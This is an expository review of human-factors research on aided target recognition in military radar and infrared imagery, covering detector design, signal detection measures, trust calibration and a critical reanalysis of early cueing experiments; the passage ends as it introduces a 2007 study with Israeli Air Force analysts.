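# Unreliable cues, attention and trust in aided target recognition

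## What target cueing is and how its effects on people are measured

Aided target recognition (AiTR) means searching radar, infrared or video imagery for targets with software that marks or names the likely ones. A person still decides what is a target. Armed forces use or test it to find vehicles, missile launchers, ships and people, usually in imagery that covers more ground than an operator can inspect closely in the time available. Each mark, or cue, may be a box on a radar image, an arrow at the edge of a screen, or a reticle that a head-mounted display (HMD) lays over the real scene. Older papers use the term automatic target cueing (ATC) for software that only points at candidates and automatic target recognition (ATR) for software that also names them, but the terms are not used consistently. According to the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures*, most ATR systems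 are AiTR systems in the broader sense.

Cues help people find what the software has marked, but people may keep their attention on the cued place or the display and miss something important elsewhere. Researchers call this attentional tunneling or, in some papers, cognitive tunneling. People may also follow a recommendation without adequately checking the evidence behind it, which is called automation bias. Since about 1980, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have tried to measure both effects and to find out how closely operators' trust in a cueing system corresponds to how well it works.

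### From sensor image to marks on a screen

In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, See, Davis and Kuperman (1997) tested observers with a simple cueing system. The images came from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed image of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. An F-15 with a modified radar collected them while flying repeatedly towards a Scud missile launcher and two other military vehicles parked at three sites in Florida. Each image measured 480 by 480 pixels, and at a resolution of about 4 feet, the launcher was roughly ten pixels long.

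Brightness in a SAR image shows the strength of the radar echo. Vehicles return strong echoes, but so do trees, so a single brightness threshold for the whole image would fill the wooded parts with detections. The first stage of the software was therefore a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, which compares each pixel with its surroundings. The common cell-averaging version averages the pixels in a ring around each pixel and flags that pixel if it is brighter than a set multiple of the average. The multiple determines the proportion of background pixels flagged by chance, if the background matches the designers' assumptions. An image of this size has 230,400 pixels, so even a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 leaves about 23 false detections.

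The detector produced a second image of the same size, in which each pixel held a score instead of a brightness. A clustering routine then grouped the pixels whose scores passed a threshold into candidate regions, or regions of interest. A third stage, a classifier, was meant to sort these candidates, but See and colleagues worked without it because there was too little imagery to train it. The boxes in their experiment therefore marked clusters of pixels that stood out from their background, and the software had not identified any of them as a launcher.

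The software found between 0 and 51 candidates per image. Earlier studies had suggested that operators would not tolerate more than about four false alarms, so the experimenters kept only the four highest-scoring candidates and centred a box of 10 by 10 pixels on each. A launcher with the fifth-highest score therefore got no box, and nothing on the screen showed that the software had found it.

Detectors have since moved from statistical thresholds and hand-designed features to deep neural networks, including general object detectors adapted to radar and, more recently, transformers (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*). The newest systems start from a foundation model, a network that learns from large amounts of unlabelled imagery before engineers adapt it to particular tasks. *SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reached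 state-of-the-art results across twelve SAR benchmarks.

In 1997, See and colleagues gave an engineering reason for keeping a person in the loop: algorithms could not handle the variety of backgrounds and target orientations, and relaxing their criteria to catch more targets produced too many false alarms for a fully automatic system. Part of that reason still holds. Recent methods score very high on the standard SAR datasets, but Zhou and colleagues report that performance often drops when the viewing angle, target configuration or sensor differs from the training conditions.

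The decision can also affect what soldiers attack. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes US Army trials in which small drones searched an area on their own and sent detections to soldiers' handheld devices. One squad leader especially liked that a soldier could "choose which one to nominate and call for engagement". The Army had not yet fielded the system in August 2025.

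### Four outcomes for an object

Each object in the scene either is or is not a target, and the software either marks it or does not. The operator can make a mistake in any of these four cases.

| | The system marks the object | The system leaves it unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Correct cue. The operator's error is to reject it. | Uncued target. The operator's error is to miss it. |
| **Not a target** | False cue. The operator's error is to accept it. | Correctly unmarked object. The operator's error is to call it a target anyway. |

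An operator who misses an uncued target or accepts a false cue repeats the software's mistake. Rejecting a correct cue instead discards good information. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a study of AI advice in medicine, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) use the general terms for errors associated with automation bias: commission errors, in which people follow an incorrect recommendation, and omission errors, in which they miss a critical event that the system did not flag.

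A person may miss an uncued target because it is hard to see, possibly for the same reason the software missed it, so a miss alone does not prove automation bias or tunneling. To attribute misses to the cues, an experimenter has to know how often people find the same targets without cues. See and colleagues made this comparison by having twelve observers view the same 180 images once with boxes and once without. Studies that lack an unaided condition can compare one cueing system with another, but they cannot show whether either is better than no cueing.

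### What "reliability" can mean

Papers on cueing often give the reliability of the aid as a single percentage, and the percentages are not always comparable. Suppose that an image holds 10 targets and 20 decoys, and that the system marks 10 objects, of which 8 are targets. All of the following figures describe its performance:

- 80% of its marks are correct (8 of 10). *Definitions and Performance Measures* calls this report reliability.
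- It marks 80% of the targets (8 of 10), which is its probability of detection, and leaves 20% unmarked.
- It marks 10% of the decoys (2 of 20).
- 90% of the objects it leaves unmarked are decoys (18 of 20).
- It classifies 87% of all objects correctly (26 of 30).

The first two figures agree only because the number of marks happens to equal the number of targets. If the same software is given 10 targets among 200 decoys, and still marks 80% of targets and 10% of decoys, it will mark 8 targets and 20 decoys, so only 29% of its marks will be correct. Yet the share of objects it classifies correctly will rise to 90% (188 of 210). A useless system that never marked anything would score even higher on that last measure, at 95%.

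Real searches are more like the second scene than the first because targets are rare. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common reason people neglect automated systems. They traced many of those alarms to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rarely the condition it detects occurs.

In the SAR experiment, the figure for how often the cues were correct ranges from 17% to 67%, depending on how it is calculated. See and colleagues chose the images so that in a third of them no box fell on a vehicle, in a third the boxes covered the launcher and one truck, and in the rest they covered all three vehicles. The launcher therefore had a box in 67% of the images. But each image had four boxes, and only 17% of all boxes were on the launcher. If a box on any of the three vehicles counts as correct, the figure is 42%. An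 observer looking only for the launcher and a commander interested in any military vehicle could reasonably describe the same cues differently.

Engineers also count false alarms per image frame, per square kilometre, per unit of time or per square degree of the sensor's view. Each count needs its own rules. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives an example from video, where one rock can set off 30 false alarms a second and the testers must decide whether to count them as one error or 30.

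### Sensitivity and response criterion

Counting how many targets people find is not enough to show that cues help them see. An observer who calls every object a target will find all of them. Signal detection theory deals with this by using two proportions together. The hit rate is the share of targets that the observer calls targets, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the observer calls targets. From these come two measures:

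d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the observer separates targets from non-targets, and a value of 0 means the observer does no better than chance. The response criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer requires before saying "target". An observer with a negative c says "target" readily, while one with a positive c is more cautious.

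For example, an observer who views 100 images with a vehicle and 100 without might report a vehicle in 90 of the first set and 30 of the second. Then z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.30) = −0.52, so d' = 1.81 and c = −0.38. The next day, the observer hears that false reports have serious consequences and becomes more careful, reporting a vehicle in 70 of the images with one and 10 of those without. The hit rate has dropped by 20 points, but d' is still 1.81 because the observer can tell the two kinds of image apart as well as before. The change appears in c, which has risen to +0.38 because the observer now needs more evidence to report a vehicle.

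Cues can change either c or d'. If people merely become more willing to say "target" about anything in a box, hits and false alarms both rise and c falls. If the box draws their attention to details they would have missed, or if they make good use of the information it provides, d' should rise. Researchers cannot distinguish these two effects from hits alone.

See and colleagues write the formulas with the terms in the opposite order because they take z from the upper tail of the normal curve, but the values are the same. In their main task the launcher was always present, so observers had to say where it was instead of whether it was there. In such tasks, researchers estimate d' from the proportion of correct answers and the number of places the observer could have chosen. The estimate therefore depends on what counts as a possible place, which is less obvious in a landscape than in a row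 of boxes.

The same two measures apply to the software. In the image with 20 decoys, the system's hit rate of 0.80 and false alarm rate of 0.10 give it a d' of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. Its designers can shift c by moving the threshold, but this reduces either uncued targets or false cues while increasing the other. Reducing both takes a better detector or better imagery. A plot of the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold is the system's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

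Most experiments also record how long people take and how confident they are. Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy. Across all the images in the SAR experiment, the boxes raised confidence without changing accuracy.

### Trust and what people do with an aid

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They place it in a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it, but they have to observe dependence, or use of the aid, because it is a behaviour.

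Operators' trust in an aid can differ from their reliance on it. An operator who doubts the cues may follow them because there is no time to search the whole image. Another may trust the aid but ignore it because displaying its output takes more effort than searching unaided. Lee and See list workload and confidence in one's own skill among the other influences on reliance, so a trust rating cannot replace a record of what the operator did.

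Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* divides dependence into compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on the aid's signal that a target is present, and reliance is taking no precaution when the aid gives no signal. A soldier complies by treating a boxed shape as a target without a second look, and relies by skipping the unboxed half of the image. (Lee and See use "reliance" for both.) In principle, compliance should depend on how often marks are correct (80% in the first example above) and reliance on how often unmarked objects are harmless (90%). Experiments can test whether people keep the two separate in practice.

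One way to measure compliance and reliance is to see how far an observer's response criterion, c, moves from its unaided value. Suppose c is 0.4 with no aid, −0.4 for objects the aid has marked with a box and 0.9 for objects it has left unmarked. The box has lowered the criterion by 0.8, which measures compliance, and its absence has raised it by 0.5, which measures reliance.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an aid, or use of it, matches the aid's actual performance. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of distrust is paper mills where operators rejected automated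 controllers. Parasuraman and Riley call the corresponding behaviours misuse, which is depending on automation too much, and disuse, which is neglecting it. They use "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the performance of the people left in charge.

Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong in particular conditions. Lee and See also consider the resolution of trust, which is how sharply it distinguishes between levels of capability, and its specificity, which is whether it attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. Suppose a detector finds nearly every vehicle in open fields but few along treelines. An operator who trusts it moderately everywhere may be about right on average but will check too much in the fields and too little along the treelines.

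Calibration is hard to measure because a trust rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular detection rate. Ventura and colleagues tried to address this by having 418 people judge an artificial intelligence system's predictions about skin lesions case by case, then comparing the judgments with the system's real performance on those cases. Participants had difficulty distinguishing trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or likely accuracy, which suggests that ratings with different names may measure much the same impression. Asking operators to estimate reliability as a percentage allows a more direct comparison, but only if the question specifies which percentage. In the scene with 200 decoys, an operator who answers "about 30%" is right about the share of marks that fall on targets but far too low about the share of targets that the system finds.

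## What formal models say an operator should do with a cue

Researchers need a standard of correct use before they can say that people follow cues too much or too little. Signal detection theory provides one by treating the cue as evidence that the operator weighs against the object's appearance. Other models deal with the time a cue saves.

### How far a mark should move the criterion

Suppose an operator inspects one object and forms an impression of how much it resembles a target. Suppose also that these impressions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that their mean is −d'/2 for non-targets and +d'/2 for targets. A target is then e^(d'x) times as likely as a non-target to produce an impression of strength x, so the two are equally likely to produce an impression at the midpoint, 0.

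If a share p of the system's marks is correct, the odds that a marked object is a target are p/(1 − p) before the operator looks at it. Multiplying these odds by e^(d'x) gives the odds after looking. When both kinds of error cost the same, the operator makes the fewest errors by saying "target" whenever the result is above 1, which means whenever x is above

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'

This is the response criterion, c, measured from the midpoint. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, credit Robinson and Sorkin (1985) with the model in which an operator uses one criterion when the aid says yes and another when it says no. For an operator with a d' of 1.5, the formula gives these values for marked objects:

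| Share of marks that are correct | Best criterion, c | Correct cues accepted | False cues accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | −1.72 | 99% | 84% |
| 80% | −0.92 | 95% | 57% |
| 50% | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| 33% | +0.47 | 61% | 11% |

A good cue should therefore raise both hits and false alarms on marked objects, so accepting some false cues is not in itself a sign of poor calibration. If 80 of 100 marks are on targets, an operator using the best criterion rejects about 4 targets and accepts about 11 false cues, making 15 errors. An operator who keeps the criterion at the midpoint, as if the marks carried no information, accepts only 5 false cues but rejects 18 targets. This makes 23 errors, compared with 20 for accepting every mark without looking.

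Operators who see less well should rely more on the marks. If haze cuts an operator's sensitivity (d') from 1.5 to 0.75, the best criterion for the same marks drops to −1.85, and an operator who uses it accepts 93% of the false marks. Evaluators therefore need an unaided baseline to judge accepted false cues, just as they do to judge misses.

For unmarked objects, p is the share that are targets. The earlier scene with 10 targets and 20 decoys had 20 unmarked objects, 2 of them targets, so p is 0.10 and the best criterion is +1.46. An operator who uses this criterion will recognise only 24% of the uncued targets, even after inspecting all of them. Without the aid, the best criterion in that scene would be +0.46, and the operator would recognise 61% of the same targets if they were no harder to see than the others. Yet the aid cuts the expected number of errors in the scene from 6.1 to 3.3.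 When all errors count equally, the best strategy therefore involves losing some uncued targets.

Misses and false alarms seldom cost the same. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the general rule, which multiplies (1 − p)/p by the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, the criterion for unmarked objects falls from +1.46 to +0.39, and the operator recognises 64% of the uncued targets. If a false alarm costs five times as much as a miss, perhaps because the operator's next step is to call for an attack, the criterion for marks that are 80% correct rises from −0.92 to +0.15, and the operator accepts 18% of false cues instead of 57%. An experimenter can fix the cost ratio by awarding points, but in the field a commander and an operator may disagree about it,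 and so about whether the operator is too trusting.

In the scene with 10 targets among 200 decoys, only 29% of marks were correct, but a mark should still make the operator much readier to say "target". Although the best criterion for a marked object is still positive, at +0.61, it would be +2.00 without the aid because targets are so rare.

### The ceiling on joint performance

The best possible result for a person and an aid depends on how much the aid reports. Suppose first that it reports the strength of its evidence and that its errors are independent of the person's. Each impression multiplies the odds, so the logarithms add up, and the best decision depends on the sum d₁x₁ + d₂x₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the two sensitivities. The average of this sum is higher for targets than for non-targets by d₁² + d₂², and its standard deviation is √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing the difference by the standard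 deviation gives the combined sensitivity:

d' = √(d₁² + d₂²)

Two observers with a d' of 1.5 each can together reach a d' of 2.12. With equal numbers of targets and non-targets, that would raise the share of correct answers from 77% to 86%.

A box conveys less than the aid's full evidence because it reduces that evidence to yes or no. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible combined sensitivity (d') with such an aid and found that it is very close to √(dH² + dA² − 0.3dHdA), where dH is the person's sensitivity and dA the aid's. If both have a d' of 1.5, the best possible combined d' is 1.96. The gain is largest when the two are about equally good. For a person with a d' of 1, adding an aid with a d' of 0.5 raises the best possible d' only to 1.08. If the aid's d' is 2, the best possible d' is 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing to the aid's performance.

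Both ceilings are too high if the person and the aid tend to make mistakes on the same objects, which is likely when both see the same blurred vehicle under the same trees. For two equally good observers whose impressions have a correlation of r, the first formula becomes d'√(2/(1 + r)). A correlation of 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 2.12 to 1.73, and with a correlation of 1 the second observer adds nothing. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue similarly that, for people and AI in general, once their errors overlap enough, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can outperform the better of the two.

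### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley tested people against these benchmarks in three experiments with about 40 participants each. Participants saw random patterns of blue and orange dots and said which colour was dominant. Each dot had a 52% chance of being one colour and a 48% chance of being the other. Participants did the task alone and with an aid that was correct 93% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of 3. The researchers told them this accuracy rate and gave them feedback after every answer. In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was.

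The aid raised participants' d' by 0.54 across the three experiments, and their accuracy from about 84% to 90%. But their d' was still 1.00 below the maximum possible with an aid that reports its strength of evidence, and 0.69 below what they could have achieved by using the best criterion for each yes or no from the aid. It was also 0.29 below what they would have achieved by leaving every decision to the better of the two, themselves or the aid. For most participants that was the aid, so copying its answers would have served them better.

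Participants shifted their criteria in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The average criterion was −0.54 after a yes from the aid, where the best value was −1.19, and +0.60 after a no, where the best was +1.19. The strength numbers made no detectable difference, and neither did the points participants could win or lose in one of the experiments. Participants knew how reliable the aid was, so ignorance of its reliability cannot explain the shortfall.

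Meyer and Kuchar use the same comparison to measure trust. They divide the gap between the criteria a person uses for marked and unmarked objects by the best gap. A ratio of 1 is perfect calibration. As the ratio falls towards 0, the person and aid together perform like the person alone, and as it grows large, they perform like the aid alone. Too much trust is therefore most damaging when the aid is poor, and too little when it is good. Participants in the dot experiments had a ratio of about 0.5.

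Meyer and Kuchar's review of earlier experiments found that people gave valid aids too little weight but continued to respond to warnings unrelated to the truth. A person who always moves the criterion by a similar, moderate amount would make both mistakes. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) varied the aid's reliability and found a pattern that fits this explanation. With an aid that was correct 60% of the time, people came close to the best possible performance, since the aid deserved little weight anyway. With aids that were correct 85% or 96% of the time, they performed better but fell much further short of what was possible. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) also varied the difficulty of the task, with 127 participants. The shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the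 task was hardest, the conditions in which people should depend on the aid most.

It is less clear what people do instead. In the 2017 data, two explanations fitted about equally well: participants either shifted their criterion too little, or deferred to the aid on some trials and ignored it on others. *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) compared these explanations in a task with numerical readings and found that a mixture of the two fitted best. Someone who shifts the criterion will still overrule a false cue if the object clearly isn't a target, whereas someone who defers to the aid will accept the cue however the object looks. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) argues that considering an aid's advice is useful only if the user can tell when the aid, or their own judgement,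 is likely to be wrong. Otherwise it is better to accept the advice routinely or ignore it altogether.

The dot task is very different from reading a radar image, because participants could see the whole stimulus, had no time limit and did not have to search for anything. But people have used aids no better in more realistic tasks. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, asked people to find knives in X-ray images of bags, again with an aid that was 93% reliable. Participants performed about as well as if they had tossed a coin whenever they and the aid disagreed, which is worse than in the dot task. Changing how common knives were, or when the aid gave its answer, made little difference. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic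 face matching task*, found that people used a face recognition system similarly poorly and did worse than the system alone.

In all these tasks the aid gave a verdict on a whole image. A target cue also tells the operator where to look, which may help more. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment by Murrell (1977) in which people looked for a slightly longer line among 16 lines in four groups. They benefited from a cue only when it showed which group to look at. The signal detection models above leave out this benefit because they assume the operator's d' is the same with or without a cue.

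### Why the best detector may not be the best partner

Engineers usually set an aid's threshold to minimise the serious errors the aid would make on its own. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that this does not give the best results once a person checks the alerts. They modelled the person and the aid as two noisy channels with some errors in common, and found that joint performance depended heavily on how the aid's threshold interacted with the person's way of monitoring.

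The scene with 10 targets among 200 decoys can illustrate this. The aid again has a d' of 2.12. The operator, by assumption, has a d' of 1.5, checks every marked object and no others, and makes errors independently of the aid. On its own, the aid makes the fewest errors with a strict threshold, at which it marks an average of 3.6 targets and 1.3 decoys. That is 7.7 errors, counting unmarked targets and marked decoys. The operator's checks reduce this only to 7.3, because they cannot recover the unmarked targets. With a looser threshold, the aid marks about 6 targets and 6 decoys and makes about 10 errors on its own, but the operator can reject most of the marked decoys, which reduces the total to 6.8.

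Loosening the threshold further eventually stops helping, because the operator has to check more decoys. At the original setting, with 8 targets and 20 decoys marked, joint errors are back up to 7.3. This calculation leaves out the effort of checking 28 objects instead of 5. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a great deal by setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind. By the same reasoning, the best threshold may differ between a fresh operator with one screen and a tired operator with four.

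### How much time a cue saves

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a simple model of search to estimate what cues are worth in time. A searcher inspects objects one by one until reaching the target, which on average happens halfway through the scene:

Unaided search time = a + nT/2

Search time with a correct cue = a + T

Here n is the number of non-target objects, T is the time it takes to inspect and dismiss one, and the constant a covers the time for confirming the target and responding. In an earlier experiment by the same group, an always-correct cue cut the time people took to find an object in a room from about 10 seconds to 5. From this, Warden and colleagues calculate that a is 4.6 seconds and T is 0.33 seconds. With about 32 objects, the equations give 9.9 seconds unaided and 4.9 seconds with a cue. These figures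 match the measured times, but the match does not test the model because a and T were calculated from those times. The group's later experiment, with 48 objects, gave a similar estimate for T, about 0.40 seconds.

The equations above apply to an arrow that points straight at the target. For a map that shows the target's position from above, Warden and colleagues add the time needed to locate that position in the forward view. If the cue is only a picture of the target, the operator still has to search, and the time becomes a' + (n − x)T/2. Here x is the number of objects that an obvious feature such as colour rules out at a glance, and a' is the time needed to compare the picture with the object. In the earlier experiment, the arrow saved about 5 seconds, the map 4 and the picture 1.

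After a correct arrow cue, the operator spends 4.6 of the 4.9 seconds confirming and responding. Operators can get even faster mainly by shortening the confirmation, which is how they come to accept false cues.

How much would it cost to check every cue properly? Suppose that 17% of cues point to the wrong object, as they did for half the participants in the later experiment, and that the real target is somewhere else in the scene. A correct cue still takes 4.9 seconds. After a wrong one, the operator spends 4.9 seconds on the cued object and then up to 9.9 seconds on an ordinary search, for a total of 14.8. The average is

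0.83 × 4.9 + 0.17 × 14.8 ≈ 6.6 seconds

This is an upper bound within the model because it counts the time for confirming and responding twice after a wrong cue, although the operator responds only once and can often dismiss a wrong object quickly. Even so, checking every cue is 3.3 seconds faster than searching unaided, and it remains faster until about half of all cues are wrong. The break-even point depends on the number of objects in the scene. With only 5 non-target objects, unaided search takes 5.4 seconds, and checking every cue is slower once more than about 9% of cues are wrong.

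The calculation assumes that an operator who checks a cued object always judges it correctly. In the later experiment, the wrongly cued objects closely resembled the targets, and participants often accepted them. The calculation also assumes that there is a target to find. If the scene contains none, the operator has to inspect all 32 objects to be sure, with or without a false cue.

In practice, people often stop before that, and neither the search equations nor the signal detection formulas include the decision to stop. They also leave out fatigue, so d' and T are the same in the fourth hour of a shift as in the first minute. Stopping matters most when a scene may hold several targets. The 5 seconds saved by a correct cue would be enough to inspect 15 more objects, nearly half of the 32 in the example, and one of them might be an uncued target. An operator who moves on after confirming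 the cued target will miss it, however good their criterion for unmarked objects.

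## Tests with still radar and infrared images

Some of these predictions can be tested with still images in which the experimenter knows the position of every target. From 1980, researchers ran such tests with radar and infrared images, often to tell engineers how good a detector had to be to be worth installing. See and colleagues reviewed the early studies in the report on their missile launcher experiment.

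### How many false cues operators can tolerate

Fulkerson (1980) asked observers to find missile sites, depots, convoys and armoured battalions in SAR images, with one type of target in each block of trials. The cueing system always marked the true target, along with one, four or eight other things, so 50%, 20% or 11% of its marks were correct. Observers were significantly faster and more accurate than without cues only when there was a single false mark. Results with four false marks did not differ significantly from those with one, and Fulkerson concluded that cues can help as long as an image has no more than four false alarms. But results with four did not differ significantly from unaided search either, so the limit could be anywhere between one and four. In a questionnaire, participants said that more than four false alarms distracted them, but that seeing too few was disconcerting.

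Jauer and colleagues (1986) recommended that designers aim for a stricter limit of one false alarm or fewer per image. Operators in their simulation designated the correct target 67% of the time without cues, and did no better with a system that produced three false alarms per image. They were correct 90% of the time with one false alarm per image and 93% with none. The conditions ranged from a low-resolution radar without cues to a higher-resolution radar with them, so sharper images may explain part of the gain over unaided operators.

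In *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991) had participants view infrared images on which a simulated cueing system had marked possible targets. Participants rated the system's tactical value and then compared the marks with the true positions. The system marked 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the targets. Its lowest false alarm level was at most one per image, and its highest was between two and eight. No version scored above about 60 out of 100. The only two that scored above 50 marked 70% or 90% of the targets and produced at most one false alarm per image. In a second experiment, reducing false alarms further made no difference to the ratings, but marking more targets raised them.

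See and colleagues cite all three studies to justify showing only four boxes per image, but the studies do not support that limit equally. Jauer and colleagues found no benefit even with only three false alarms, and Becker and colleagues measured opinions, which may not match how much a system helps. A fixed limit also does not adjust for the size of the scene. In the earlier calculation with 10 targets and 200 decoys, the operator and the aid together made fewer errors when the aid marked about six decoys than when it marked one.

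### Aids that name ships

Other early experiments tested only identification, not search. Weisgerber and Savage (1990) showed people infrared images of seven classes of ship at three distances. Each person identified 126 images alone and 126 with an aid that recommended a class and was correct 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. People identified more ships correctly with the aid at every level of accuracy, and they gained most from the 90% aid. They were also more confident with it.

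An aid that is wrong half the time can help here because there are seven possible answers, and a guess is right only 14% of the time. If the aid's errors are spread evenly over the other six classes, each of those has a probability of about 8%, so the recommended class is six times as likely as any one alternative. With the 90% aid, it is 54 times as likely. By contrast, a system that sorts equal numbers of targets and non-targets and is correct 50% of the time is no better than guessing.

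Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) repeated the task with a time limit of 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds. Only the 70% and 90% aids significantly improved accuracy. Extra time made no difference to accuracy, and even the best aid saved only about 0.3 seconds per decision. Adams (1991) distorted the images instead and found that an accurate aid helped most when the distortion was worst. This agrees with the formal models, in which people should depend more on an aid when their own view is poor.

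These totals do not show how often people accepted a wrong recommendation. Someone who copied the 90% accurate aid on every trial would score 90%, which could be far better than they would score unaided, despite complete automation bias. To detect the bias, an experimenter has to look separately at the trials where the aid was wrong.

### Finding a missile launcher

See and colleagues made a similar separation by dividing their images according to what the boxes marked. None of their twelve observers had operational experience with radar, though nine had taken part in earlier SAR experiments. Each observer saw 180 images in both conditions, for 360 trials in one session of about 90 minutes. The 180 images came from 87 originals and 11 mirror images, so observers saw many of these 98 more than once even within a block.

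The experimenters told observers to look for three bright returns close together and to recognise the launcher by its length. The launcher was about 44 feet long, and the larger of the two other vehicles, a truck, was about 30 feet, a difference of only three or four pixels. Observers clicked where they thought the launcher was, and a click within 10 pixels of its centre counted as correct. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They could choose any object, with or without a box, and could switch the boxes off.

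Observers found the launcher in 79% of images, with or without boxes. Their sensitivity (d') was 1.8 in both conditions, and correct answers took an average of 5.4 seconds without boxes and 5.5 with them. Only their confidence changed overall, from 4.1 to 4.4.

Confidence rose most at the site with the most clutter, which See and colleagues call "sparse" because its pines were scattered. With boxes, confidence there rose from 3.1 to 3.8, while accuracy went from 63% to 62%. See and colleagues consider greater confidence a benefit because they prefer a confident operator to an equally accurate one who lacks confidence. But it could also be a risk if the operator's next step is to call for an attack, because the operator would be surer of about the same number of mistakes.

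Accuracy varied much more when See and colleagues separated the images by what the boxes marked:

| | Open site | Treeline site | Sparse site | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes, all images | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Boxes, all images | 94% | 83% | 62% | 79% |
| Boxes on no vehicle | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Boxes on the launcher and truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

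They concluded that when all the cues are false, people perform worse than they would with no cues at all.

### Whether the false cues did the harm

That conclusion depends on comparing 71%, which comes only from the 60 images in which the detector failed to put a box on any vehicle, with 79%, the average over all 180 images. See and colleagues did not assign good and bad boxes to images at random. In those 60 images, the detector scored at least four other things higher than the vehicles. Observers looking for bright returns may have found the same images difficult without any boxes.

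A fair baseline would be unaided accuracy on the same 60 images. Every observer also searched those images without boxes, but See and colleagues report unaided scores only by site. In their discussion, they attribute the results to the quality of the cues and do not consider that some images may have been harder than others.

The site averages are a partial check on whether the boxes affected accuracy. Each site had equal numbers of the three kinds of image, and observers saw all of them with and without boxes. If the boxes had no effect and the images simply differed in difficulty, average accuracy at each site should be the same in both conditions. The averages do match to within three percentage points at every site. But they would also match if false boxes reduced accuracy and boxes on vehicles raised it by about the same amount, which is plausible for cues that sometimes help and sometimes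 mislead. The published figures are consistent with both explanations.

The results from the open site are hard to explain by cue quality alone. Every observer found the launcher in every image when all four boxes were false, but accuracy was only 86% when three of the boxes were on vehicles. False boxes are unlikely to have helped, so the images with only false boxes were probably easier. The boxes may also have caused some of the errors in the other images. Vehicles are easy to spot on open ground, so the observer's main problem is telling the launcher from the truck, and boxes on both do not help with that. A box 10 pixels wide may even have hidden the ends of a launcher 11 pixels long, although observers could switch it off.

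At the sparse site, finding the group of vehicles was probably the harder part. Observers located the launcher in 82% of images when boxes marked all three vehicles and in 53% when boxes marked only two of them, the launcher and the truck. Both sets of images had one box on the launcher and three elsewhere. See and colleagues suggest that operators notice whether a system's false alarms fall on vehicles or on clutter, and trust it accordingly. The box on the third vehicle may also have helped by completing the group of three returns that observers were looking for. But the two sets of images may have differed in difficulty here too.

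The same problem affects response times. With no box on any vehicle, observers took 14.5 seconds on average to find the launcher at the sparse site. Across all the images from that site, however, they took 8.4 seconds without boxes and 7.6 with them. The boxes most clearly slowed observers at the open site, where searches took 3.2 seconds without boxes and about a second longer with them, and accuracy did not improve.

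The sensitivity scores give even weaker evidence that false boxes did harm. See and colleagues found no significant difference in d' between unaided search and search with only false boxes. They calculated d' as if observers were choosing among the three vehicles, but an observer misled by a box on a tree has chosen a fourth location, so the values for images with only false boxes are doubtful.

Observers' confidence shows more clearly than their accuracy how they used the boxes. At the sparse site, they were about equally accurate when no box was on a vehicle (51%) and when boxes marked the launcher and the truck (53%), but their average confidence was 2.5 in the first case and 4.3 in the second. They apparently realised that four boxes on vegetation were useless. With boxes on two real vehicles, they were fairly confident but still wrong nearly half the time, perhaps because they often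 chose the truck. Knowing where the wrong clicks fell would settle this, but See and colleagues do not report it.

### Analysts who knew how reliable the marks were

Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, avoided part of this problem by setting the quality of the marks. Their participants were 12 expert SAR image analysts from the Israeli Air Force. The researchers placed 10 to 18 objects, some targets and the rest distractors, on each radar background in formations based on combat doctrine. The analysts clicked on every object they thought was a target.

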